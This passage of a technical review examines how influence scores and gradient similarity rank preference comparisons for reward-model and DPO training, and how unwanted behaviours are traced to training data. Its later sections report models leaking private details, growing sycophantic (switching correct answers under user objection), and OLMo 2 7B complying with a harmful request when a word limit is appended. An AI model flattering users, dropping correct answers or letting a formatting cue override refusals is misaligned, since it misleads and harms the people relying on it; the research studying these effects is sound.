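which is about ±3 points for any accuracy between 55% and 70%. If two models took separate tests of this size, the interval around the difference would be about ±4 points. The result would then fit anything from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of nearly 6.

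A paired analysis would be more precise here because both models were evaluated on the same test comparisons. It counts only the comparisons that the two models rank differently. If there were 150 of these, the interval would be ±2.4 points. A gain of 15 comparisons would be significant only if the models ranked fewer than about 59 differently, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias do not report that number.

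The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test comparisons. Retraining also adds randomness. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer affected their reward models enough to justify training 3 to 10 versions and keeping the best. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report no repeated runs. They also chose the best deletion rate using the test comparisons, which makes a small positive result more likely even if pruning does nothing.

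Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, deleting a random 15% should lower accuracy by only 0.3 points, so matching the full dataset's accuracy with 15% less data is weak evidence for influence scores. A gain of 1.5 points would equal the gain expected from collecting 2.6 times as many comparisons. Detecting a gain of that size four times out of five would take about 5,000 test comparisons, assuming that the two models disagreed on 15% of them.

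OpenAI's attempts to filter the dataset generally made its reward models worse. Keeping the labels that labelers were less sure of worked better than omitting them, and excluding the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Those filters removed doubtful labels, and a label that is right only 60% of the time still carries some information. Influence scores are supposed to find comparisons that make the reward model worse, so they could succeed where the other filters failed, but this experiment is too small to show that they do.

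### Deleting the most helpful comparisons

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also deleted the most helpful comparisons. Deleting the top 30% ranked by influence lowered accuracy to roughly 56%, and deleting the top 30% ranked by gradient similarity lowered it to 50%, the same as guessing. Deleting 30% of the data at random should lower accuracy by only about half a point, so both methods found comparisons that together mattered a great deal. The six-point gap between the methods is larger than its interval of about ±4.4 points, so this result is more reliable than the gain from deleting harmful comparisons.

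The researchers conclude that gradient similarity is better at finding helpful comparisons and that influence may be better at finding harmful ones. They speculate that curvature explains the difference. In their account, helpful comparisons concern things the model has barely learned, where the loss is fairly flat. The inverse Hessian is then close to the identity matrix, so ignoring it does little harm. Harmful comparisons lie where the loss is steep, and they conflict with most of the training data. Gradient similarity can detect this conflict but can't measure how surprising it is.

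Their own rankings fit this explanation badly. The two methods agreed strongly on the worst comparisons, but barely more than they would by chance on the best. If the inverse Hessian were close to the identity for helpful comparisons, the methods would rank those comparisons in nearly the same order. The point about surprise is doubtful too, because gradient similarity also includes the factor 1 − σ(Δ), which measures how surprising a label is.

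The two methods agree strongly on which comparisons are worst. If they delete mostly the same comparisons, the retrained models should perform about equally well. Either the few comparisons on which the methods differ matter a lot, or the advantage of influence at 10% is mostly noise. Noise seems more likely, given the size of the test.

The two methods may agree on the most harmful comparisons simply because those comparisons are extreme. According to *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025), several gradient-based detectors rely on the idea that mislabeled examples have unusually large gradients pointing away from those of correctly labeled ones. Both methods would rank such examples near the bottom. In experiments on reasoning data, *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that a few outliers accounted for most of the harmful influence.

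Among the comparisons ranked most helpful, a shared cue such as length could explain both the disagreement and the collapse to chance. Suppose the reward model relies only on length, and people chose the longer summary in 57 of 100 comparisons. Gradient similarity would rank those 57 as helpful. Deleting any one of them would barely change the model, but deleting 30 leaves 27 wins for longer summaries and 43 for shorter ones, so the retrained model prefers shorter summaries and its accuracy falls to 43%.

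Influence scores give less weight to such a cue, because the loss has high curvature in a direction that many comparisons share. The comparisons scored as most helpful should therefore be more varied, and deleting them would leave more of the cue intact. The remaining accuracy of 56% is close to that of always choosing the longer summary, though this may be a coincidence. Measuring how often each retrained model prefers the longer summary would test this explanation.

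Errors in the Hessian, which was calculated from small random batches, could also have distorted the influence ranking. Scoring the data again with different batches would show how stable the ranking is. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that influence scores may tolerate some errors in the Hessian but be very sensitive to others.

Experiments on other tasks do not show a consistent advantage for either method. Kwon and colleagues found relevant math examples much more reliably with DataInf than with gradient similarity, the opposite of the result for helpful summaries. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They checked whether gradient similarity and two curvature-based methods ranked those sentences highly. The results varied with the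 method, the size of the model and what it had to learn. A correction meant to make one of the curvature estimates more accurate did not clearly improve the results.

### Adding new labels instead

Sun and colleagues keep the old comparisons and use influence to decide which new responses to label. Their aim is to keep the reward model reliable as reinforcement learning changes the language model's responses. The method has five steps:

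1. Train three LoRA reward models on Anthropic-HH and use their average score to train the language model, saving every response it writes along the way.
2. Keep the half of the responses on which the three reward models disagree most.
3. From those, keep the half with the most helpful influence scores. This leaves a quarter of all the responses.
4. Have GPT-4 rate each one from 1 to 5, and convert the rating to each reward model's own scale. A rating of 4, for example, becomes that model's 80th-percentile score.
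5. Train the reward models to predict these scores, then train the language model again.

The influence score in step 3 is the cosine similarity between the average validation gradient and the update the optimizer would make for the new response, summed over the passes through the data. It does not use the Hessian. The method thus looks for helpful examples using gradient similarity, which did best at this task in the TL;DR experiment. The cosine also removes the gradients' length, so an extreme example can't rank high merely because the model fits it badly.

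The table shows how often the reward models ranked Anthropic's test comparisons correctly. GPT-4 also rated the random quarter, so the last two columns differ mainly in how Sun and colleagues chose the responses.

| Reward model | Test set | Standard baseline | Random quarter | Selected quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Helpful | 62.3% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2B | Harmless | 62.7% | 66.1% | 68.5% |
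| Gemma-7B | Helpful | 65.2% | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-7B | Harmless | 64.8% | 69.2% | 71.2% |

New ratings for randomly chosen responses account for more than half of each improvement. Selection using both filters together adds another 2 to 3 points. Sun and colleagues also tried each filter alone and found that both contributed.

However, the selection step used validation gradients from the helpful and harmless test sets, so it favored responses that resembled the test data. Repeating the selection with a separate validation set would show how much of the 2 to 3 points remains.

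The language models trained with the refined reward models also improved. A larger reward model, built on Llama2-13B, scored their responses 0.12 to 0.19 points higher on average than those of models refined with a random quarter, which averaged between 0.61 and 0.79. But these scores seem to vary a lot between runs. In a separate test of the two cutoffs, the same 50% settings gave averages of 0.66 to 0.83, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 in the main results. One average from that test, 0.75, was below the 0.79 that random selection achieved in the same setting.

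Sun and colleagues also flipped 20% of the original preference labels before training. Their method still scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher than random selection, a similar margin to the one with unaltered labels. Its scores fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points, so the new ratings did not fully make up for the flipped labels, which stayed in the dataset. GPT-4 judged the responses in this test too, but three of the four sets of win, tie and loss rates exactly match ones from the unflipped experiment. That looks like a copying error, so those rates are best ignored.

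Developers can also keep every comparison and change how much each one counts. *DORM* (2025) starts with weights based on the reward model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the labels, then adjusts them to improve validation performance. With 50,000 comparisons, a 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way scored 90.5% on RewardBench, matching models trained on far more data. Influence scores are better suited to small changes in weight than to deletion, because they are derivatives with respect to those weights.

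## Influence scores in direct preference optimization

Deleting the most harmful comparisons did not clearly improve the reward model in the TL;DR experiment. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model, so a bad comparison affects the chatbot directly. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) calculated influence scores for DPO and found that the comparisons with the most helpful scores were not the best ones to train on.

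### The implicit reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a language model π that earns high rewards r without drifting far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. If β is the strength of the penalty on drifting, the best possible model gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

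r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Every language model is therefore the best possible model for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal that reward. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Writing w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one, the reward margin is

Δ = β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)].

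DPO puts this margin into the usual preference loss, −log σ(Δ), and adjusts the language model to reduce that loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (log 20 + log 2) = 0.37, and the implied probability of the label is 59%.

The reference model stays fixed, so ∇Δ is β(g_w − g_l), where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability. The formula of Zhang and colleagues for the influence of one comparison is

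β² (1 − σ(Δ)) · mean over v of [(1 − σ(Δᵥ)) (g_w,v − g_l,v)]ᵀ (g_w − g_l),

where v runs over the validation comparisons. High scores here mark helpful comparisons. Unlike the earlier formula for reward models, this one has no Hessian, because Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. They call the result exact influence, but it is gradient similarity.

### Training on a third of the data

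Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 training, 3,000 validation and 300 test comparisons from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five passes over the training data. After each pass they scored every training comparison, split the comparisons into thirds by score and continued training separately on each third. Continuing from the existing model is a fair test because influence scores describe small adjustments to that model better than they predict a new training run.

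| Comparisons used | Loss on test comparisons | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring third | rose | fell below zero |
| Middle third | fell steadily | rose |
| Highest-scoring third | fell, then rose | kept rising |

Both models showed this pattern. It also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used overlapping groups, each with 60% of the comparisons.

The result for the lowest third is what influence scores should predict. The result for the highest third is harder to explain, because a rising margin normally means a falling loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that once a margin is large, raising it further barely lowers the loss. Suppose ten test comparisons each have a margin of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. Training then raises two of the margins to 10 and lowers the other eight to −0.5, so the model now ranks those eight incorrectly. The average margin rises to 1.6,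 but the average loss also rises, to 0.78.

Overconfidence can produce the same two curves without changing any ranking. Suppose one comparison has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of −2. Doubling both margins raises the average margin from 0.5 to 1 and the average loss from 1.09 to 2.01, but the model still ranks only the first comparison correctly. Zhang and colleagues tracked the averages but not the share of test comparisons ranked correctly, which would show whether the model's preferences got worse or only more extreme.

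### Why the highest scores might mislead

Zhang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to an imperfect validation set. Preference labels depend on who gives them, so the average validation gradient points only roughly toward what people want. In their calculation, validation errors add random noise to each score, with more noise for comparisons that have larger gradients, so scores at the two ends of the ranking are the least reliable.

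Random noise would shrink the advantage of high scores but shouldn't reverse it, since the top comparisons would still be better than the middle ones on average. Labeler bias is not a good explanation either, because GPT-4 rated the responses in all three sets, so learning its biases should lower the loss on the test comparisons.

The explanation works better for a model that has learned the main pattern. Suppose 10% of the validation labels are wrong, and the model gives correct labels a margin of 2 and wrong ones a margin of −2. Each wrong label then has a weight of 0.88 in the validation gradient, and each correct one has a weight of only 0.12. The wrong labels therefore make up 45% of the total weight and nearly cancel the correct ones. The remaining direction may depend mostly on chance features of the particular 3,000 comparisons.

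*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite weighting for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. It gives target examples more weight when the model already prefers the good response, because such behavior should be easier to strengthen. In DPO, this would also give wrong validation labels less weight, though *PRISM* did not test it there.

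A simpler explanation is that training on 1,667 comparisons is not a small change. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, note that training on one example can shrink the effect of a similar one, which the sum of their scores doesn't reflect. The highest-scoring comparisons all have gradients similar to the same average validation gradient, so their effects probably overlap a lot. Their gradients also tend to be large, so each update moves the model further. The test loss fell at first, which suggests that fewer updates or a lower learning rate might have prevented the overfitting.

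Zhang and colleagues instead propose the truncated influence function, which equals 1 if a comparison's score lies between a lower and an upper percentile cutoff, and 0 otherwise. A developer keeps the comparisons that get a 1 and discards both ends of the ranking. The middle includes comparisons that the model has already learned, whose scores are close to zero because 1 − σ(Δ) is small. Zhang and colleagues count these comparisons as high-quality data, but the model can't learn much more from them.

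### The missing Hessian

Using the identity matrix assumes that the loss is equally curved in every direction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured the curvature of part of a DPO-trained model and found eigenvalues from −143 to about 150. Curvature also varies between comparisons. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), gradient size jumped suddenly in 21% of the steps that included comparisons from the highest-curvature quarter, compared with 5% of the steps that included the low-curvature comparisons the method kept.

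Gradient similarity may therefore partly explain the overfitting. The comparisons it ranks as most helpful may share a cue such as length, as in the TL;DR experiment by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, and using the Hessian to account for curvature would probably make the highest-scoring third more varied. The finding that low-scoring comparisons are harmful is less likely to depend on the Hessian, since the two methods mostly agreed on the worst summaries.

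For language models, Moya and colleagues use a damped version of the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the measured Hessian, because inverting a Hessian with negative eigenvalues would reverse the sign of part of the score. They study ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature such as length. Training on ties with randomly assigned winners teaches a model to ignore that feature. A tie's influence is its estimated effect on how much such features change the reward margins.

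In their experiments, the highest-scoring ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of random ties did. High influence scores can therefore be a useful guide in DPO, but ties are a special case, and the experiments targeted a specific fault instead of general validation loss. Testing whether the middle third is best would require repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a curvature estimate and the same number of updates.

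### Good for one model, bad for another

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a comparison depends on the model. Their method selected different comparisons for different models, with more overlap between models from the same family. Training on these selections usually produced better chatbots than training on comparisons filtered by GPT-4's ratings or by an outside reward model, neither of which depends on the model being trained.

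This evidence is indirect because the outside filters use different criteria and could therefore do worse even if the same comparisons were best for every model. A direct test would train one model on the comparisons selected for another, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

Other studies suggest that models do largely agree on difficulty, at least. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used different models to choose the hardest 10% of a dataset, then trained reward models on each selection. The choice of scoring model made little difference, because the models generally found the same comparisons hard. However, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* found that overly difficult comparisons hurt four language models and that a model's capacity determined how much difficulty it could handle.

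These two findings are compatible, because models could rank comparisons by difficulty in much the same order but differ in the difficulty at which comparisons become harmful. Influence scores may vary more between models than difficulty, because they also depend on the directions of the gradients. They also change during training. *LSC-DPO* (2026) shows that the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss both shrink as margins grow, so a comparison can have a high score after one pass over the data and a score near zero after five.

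A low score is therefore not enough reason to call a comparison corrupted. A flipped label is wrong whichever model trains on it, whereas a score depends on the model, the stage of training and the validation set. Suppose two answers to a legal question differ mainly in whether they give the right filing deadline. A large model can learn from this comparison that accuracy matters. A small model that has no information about filing deadlines can learn only from other differences, perhaps in tone, so the comparison could harm it even though the label is correct.

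Some comparisons will rank lowest even when few labels are wrong, so a low rank alone doesn't show that a label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the 36% of comparisons that their final selection method rejected. The trained model beat the starting model in 61% to 64% of cases on three benchmarks. If most of the rejected labels had been wrong, training on them should have made the model worse.

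Someone who wants to clean a dataset for general use could score its comparisons with several models. If a comparison appears to harm all of them, its label is worth checking. If it appears to harm only one, leaving it out of that model's training is safer than deleting it from the dataset.

### Two cheaper scores

Gradients are slow to compute, so Zhang and colleagues looked for substitutes that need only forward passes, in which a model calculates the probabilities of existing responses.

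The loss difference requires an auxiliary model, a copy of the language model trained on the validation set. It is the loss on a training comparison under the current model minus the loss under the auxiliary model. If training on the validation set helps the model fit the comparison, the difference is positive. Suppose the auxiliary model is a single gradient step of size η away from the current one. A first-order approximation then gives

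ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ − η∇L) ≈ η ∇Lᵀ∇ℓ,

which is η times the gradient similarity. In practice the auxiliary model takes many steps, so the match is looser.

The implicit reward margin is Δ itself and needs no validation set, but it is less directly linked to influence. A model that has learned the general pattern gives high margins to comparisons that fit it, and these comparisons also tend to agree with the validation set. However, a very high margin makes 1 − σ(Δ) small, which moves the influence score back toward zero.

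After early training, the loss difference correlated with influence at 0.77 on the Qwen model, and the margin correlated with it at 0.67 on the Llama model. By the fifth pass, the margin's correlation on Llama had fallen to 0.06. The model had probably memorized many training comparisons by then, so a high margin no longer meant that a comparison fitted the general pattern. The margin is therefore a better substitute for influence when calculated early in training.

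Moya and colleagues show that if the differences between the two responses in ties follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary training data, a tie with a larger margin, in either direction, has a larger expected influence. There is no such guarantee for ordinary comparisons, and other research on margins is inconsistent. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, note that some studies favor comparisons with large reward gaps and others favor small ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, found that implicit margins and those from a separate reward model often lead to opposite evaluations of the same comparison.

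Zhang and colleagues combine the two substitutes for influence, the loss difference and the margin, by keeping only comparisons in the middle range of both. On Llama after one pass, 77% of the comparisons they kept were also selected by influence, compared with 67% for the loss difference alone and 70% for the margin alone. Much of this overlap may be due to chance, since the margin still reached 55% after the fifth pass, when it was almost uncorrelated with influence.

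### Ten hours or five minutes

The following times are for the 5,000 training and 3,000 validation comparisons on one H100 chip.

| Step | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation gradients | 1 h 18 min | 3 h 56 min |
| Training gradients and scores | 2 h | 6 h 3 min |
| Total for influence | 3 h 17 min | 9 h 58 min |
| Total for both substitutes | 2 min 4 s | 4 min 59 s |

Zhang and colleagues also list speeds in pairs per second, but the influence figures are in seconds per pair. At 4.35 pairs per second, scoring 5,000 comparisons with Llama would take 19 minutes, not six hours. The speeds for the substitutes, about 33 pairs per second with Llama, have the correct unit.

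The five minutes cover the forward passes but not the training of the auxiliary model. A training step usually takes about three times as long as a forward pass, so one pass over 3,000 validation comparisons would add roughly another five minutes. That makes the speedup closer to 60-fold than 120-fold. Both methods also need a partly trained language model to start from.

The influence calculation could probably be much faster too. Min and colleagues used LoRA and compressed gradients, and needed 0.40 seconds per comparison for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, the 8,000 gradients here would take less than an hour.

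### What the selection gained

The main experiment used 48,908 comparisons from UltraFeedback for training and 12,227 for validation. Zhang and colleagues trained five models on 52% to 64% of the training comparisons, using DPO and a related method, SLiC. For each model, every filter kept the same share. AI judges compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. The table shows the DPO-trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts.

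| Model | All data | Random selection | GPT-4 ratings | Outside reward model | Loss difference and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1% | 64.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

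Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.58% over training on all the data. This gain is relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%. The average gain across the five models, four benchmarks and two training methods is 8.9 percentage points, with 10.1 for DPO and 7.6 for SLiC.

The selected data did better than the full data in all 40 of these combinations, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But the size of the gain is uncertain. Adding the validation comparisons to the full training set lowered Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4% to 73.2%. More data of the same kind should not do that much harm, so single training runs probably vary by several points. Zhang and colleagues also chose the percentile cutoffs after seeing how different values performed on the benchmarks.

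Much of the gain does not require influence scores. On AlpacaEval, filtering with the outside reward model raised the win rate by 5.3 points on average, more than half of the combined method's 9.4-point gain. A selection rule by Huang, Wu and colleagues, based on both kinds of reward margin, nearly matched the combined method on Qwen3-8B-Base, but not on Llama.

Using the implicit margin alone gave Llama a slightly lower AlpacaEval win rate than using all the data, 77.3%. The loss difference alone reached 84.4%. Adding the margin to the loss difference helped, but the combination also removed more comparisons, so better selection may not be the only reason for the improvement.

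On Pythia-410M, Zhang and colleagues also selected comparisons with the truncated influence function itself. Win rates on three benchmarks were within about 1.3 points of those for the low-compute substitutes. The substitutes therefore lost little performance compared with gradient similarity, at least on a small model.

The combined method also tolerated a noisy validation set. With 40% of the validation labels flipped, Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% from training on all the data. The margin does not depend on validation labels, and random flips mostly weaken the validation gradient without reversing it. A validation set with a consistent bias toward long or flattering answers would be a harder test.

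## Side effects on truthfulness, bias and privacy traced to preference data

A developer may start from an unwanted behavior instead of a suspect label. Suppose a chatbot that used to keep a phone number private now reveals it, and the developer wants to know which comparisons caused the change. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five behaviors before and after preference training and used influence scores to trace the changes to Anthropic-HH. They found large side effects but did not remove any comparisons to check the attributions. Later studies of other behaviors ran that check, with mixed results.

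### Five behaviors at three stages

Li and colleagues used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from about 100,000 comparisons. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For PPO they used a public reward model with 6 billion parameters, which ranked 69% of held-out comparisons correctly.

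| Behavior | Test | Change by the end of PPO or DPO | Where most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw toxic text | No clear change | – |
| Stereotypical bias | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotypes | Agreement rose by 150%, from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Machine ethics | Say whether 983 immoral actions are wrong | Errors fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Spread over the stages |
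| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details in 1,800 conversations | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |

The changes of 150%, 25% and 12% are averages over the models and both training methods. They appear to be relative, since the paper describes the drop in ethics errors as a 31% improvement.

The apparent improvement in ethics may only reflect a greater tendency to answer "Yes". The prompts for both the bias test and the ethics test end with "Between Yes and No, I choose". "Yes" is the biased answer in the bias test and the correct answer in the ethics test, where every action is wrong. Such a tendency would therefore make a model look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in bias comes from sycophancy. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show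 whether the models had learned to distinguish right from wrong.

Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after PPO or DPO, though both changes were small enough to be noise. The text of the dataset suggests an explanation that doesn't rely on influence scores. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the chosen responses, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO also push the model away from responses people rejected.

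### From a behavior to a score

The attribution has five steps:

1. Convert the trained model to LoRA form. Li and colleagues had trained every weight, but the error bound for DataInf, their influence method, favors small adapters. They subtracted each layer's old weights from its new ones and kept a rank-4 approximation of the difference.
2. Define the behavior with test pairs. Each pair has a prompt from the benchmark, the model's answer before the training stage and its answer afterwards.
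3. Choose the loss for that stage. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the average of −log π over the tokens of the chosen response, where π is the probability the model gives each token. For PPO, it is the reward model's preference loss, −log σ(Δ). For DPO, it is the same formula with the implicit reward margin.
4. Calculate each training example's influence Iᵢ on the average loss over the test pairs.
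5. Divide every score by the largest absolute score, reverse the sign and average over the n training examples:

C = −(1/n) Σ Iᵢ / maxⱼ |Iⱼ|.

A positive C is supposed to mean that the data pushed the model toward its new behavior, whether good or bad. That is true only if the new answer is the chosen one in each test pair, but the paper's definition lists the old answer first.

Li and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that all three losses are convex, but the losses are convex only in the model's outputs, not in its weights. They also don't report how much of the weight change the rank-4 approximation captures.

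### What the averages can show

The table gives C averaged over the four models, calculated from the published scores.

| Behavior | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Machine ethics | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Truthfulness | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Privacy | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The scores for bias and truthfulness are highest in supervised fine-tuning, and those for privacy are highest in PPO and DPO. Each behavior also changed most in the stages where its scores are highest, which Li and colleagues count as support for their method. The pattern is less consistent across individual models. For example, the DPO score for truthfulness is 0.08 for one Pythia model and −0.02 for another.

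However, C describes what a little more training on the same data would do, not how much the data contributed to a change. A positive C for privacy, for example, predicts that more training would lead to more leaks. Influence scores sum to roughly zero at the minimum of the training loss, so a fully trained model would have a C of about zero for every behavior, however much the data had changed it. C can differ from zero because training stopped early or because the LoRA conversion moved the model off its minimum.

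Dividing by the largest score is also a problem because a single extreme comparison can shrink C for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small or negative C typically means a few examples drive most of the change. They attribute the smaller models' higher scores to their lower parameter counts. But the PPO scores show the same pattern, even though they seem to come from one reward model shared by all four models.

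An average also can't show whether the effect comes from a small part of the dataset or is spread across it. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons have a normalized score of 1 and the rest have 0. C is then 0.05, and by these estimates deleting the 5,000 would remove the whole effect. C would also be about 0.05 if one comparison scored 1 and all the others 0.05, but then deleting 5,000 would remove only about a twentieth of the effect.

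To test individual scores, Li and colleagues picked comparisons that seemed harmful and then checked their scores, which mostly matched expectations. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen response begins by saying that some stereotypes are well founded. In another, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the chosen response recommends malware. Reading the highest-scoring comparisons would have been a better test, because it would also have revealed false alarms. The paper proposes using the scores to remove harmful examples, but it did not confirm any of its attributions by removing data or retraining.

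### From the reward model to the chatbot

For PPO, the scores describe the reward model, not the chatbot. Min and colleagues had an easier task, because they measured each comparison's influence on the reward model's own validation loss. A comparison affects the chatbot only through reinforcement learning. If θ stands for the reward model's parameters, φ for the chatbot's and B for the behavior, the chain rule gives

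dB/dε = (dB/dφ) · (dφ/dθ) · (dθ/dε).

The last factor comes from the usual influence formula, and the first is an ordinary gradient. The middle factor is difficult because it describes how the result of a whole reinforcement learning run would change if the reward model changed slightly. Calculating it directly would mean differentiating through every round of generating responses and updating the language model. *PILAF* (2025), which is about choosing which responses to label, also treats the final language model as an implicit function of the reward model's parameters.

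If reinforcement learning reached the best possible model, the reward model would be enough to predict how a comparison affects behavior. The formula behind DPO would apply, so the comparison's effect on the log-odds of one response over another would equal its effect on their reward margin divided by β, the penalty strength. Li and colleagues set β to 0.05, so raising the margin by 0.1 would multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4. At that setting, small errors in the estimated margin would become large errors in the predicted behavior.

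Real training does not reach this ideal. The chatbot learns only from responses it writes, so a higher score for a response it never writes has no direct effect. It may also find high-scoring responses unlike any in the comparisons or the test pairs.

Other researchers have applied influence analysis to the reinforcement learning stage. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores the responses that a model writes during PPO. Discarding about half of these responses in each round let a 2.7-billion-parameter model become less toxic in fewer than half as many rounds. But *BXRL* (2026) points out that such scores cover only the current update and miss its effect on the data the model collects later. The scores also trace behavior to the model's own responses, not to human comparisons.

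In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace bad responses back to preference comparisons using similarity instead of influence. For each bad response, they look for nearby comparisons whose differences between chosen and rejected features average to the features of that response. They train the reward model to make those comparisons' labels less likely, then use it to fine-tune the chatbot on the prompts where it failed. They report better responses, but this doesn't prove that the selected comparisons caused the bad responses, since the extra fine-tuning targets the failures directly. The method also explains why a response has a high reward, but what matters is whether that reward is higher than the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

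### Attributions tested by retraining

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides the clearest confirmation. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. It always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request.

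Xiao and Aranguri averaged the model's internal activations over each response, then subtracted the activations for the old refusals from those for the new harmful answers to get a direction for the behavior. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected activations matched that direction. In the top pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

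Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful response rate by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%, with a small loss in math performance. Removing every pair with a response from any of four source models cut it by 84%. This larger reduction doesn't imply better targeting of harmful pairs, because removing those four models' pairs would have removed about 37% of the data if all 20 source models had contributed equally.

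The same experiment gives some support to influence scores. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs by a version of gradient similarity, and removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior too. This method did better than the activation method when they removed the fewest pairs and worse when they removed 30,000, and it needed about ten times as much computing. *Concept Influence* (2026) connects the two approaches by showing that simple activation-based methods are first-order approximations to a form of influence.

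Movva and colleagues found a similar fault in Chatbot Arena votes, where users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without lowering general performance.

The activation method failed on a different side effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing as many as 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs did not fix this. Only 11 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and the chosen response did not give in to a false objection in any of them.

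Retraining instead traced the behavior to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced the behavior at a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues found that 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of this type were enough to reproduce the full effect, so no small group of pairs was responsible.

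The effects of supervised fine-tuning may be even harder to trace to training data, which matters because supervised fine-tuning caused most of the changes in bias and truthfulness in Li and colleagues' experiments. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, including a curvature-based influence estimate, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

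Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of these behaviors. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in earlier training and that fine-tuning merely made it act like an assistant. But influence scores also did poorly when they introduced the cause themselves, by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the half of the data with the highest influence scores lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to 12.2%, while removing a random half lowered it to 13.9%. Removing the half that an AI judge rated worst eliminated the harmful answers.

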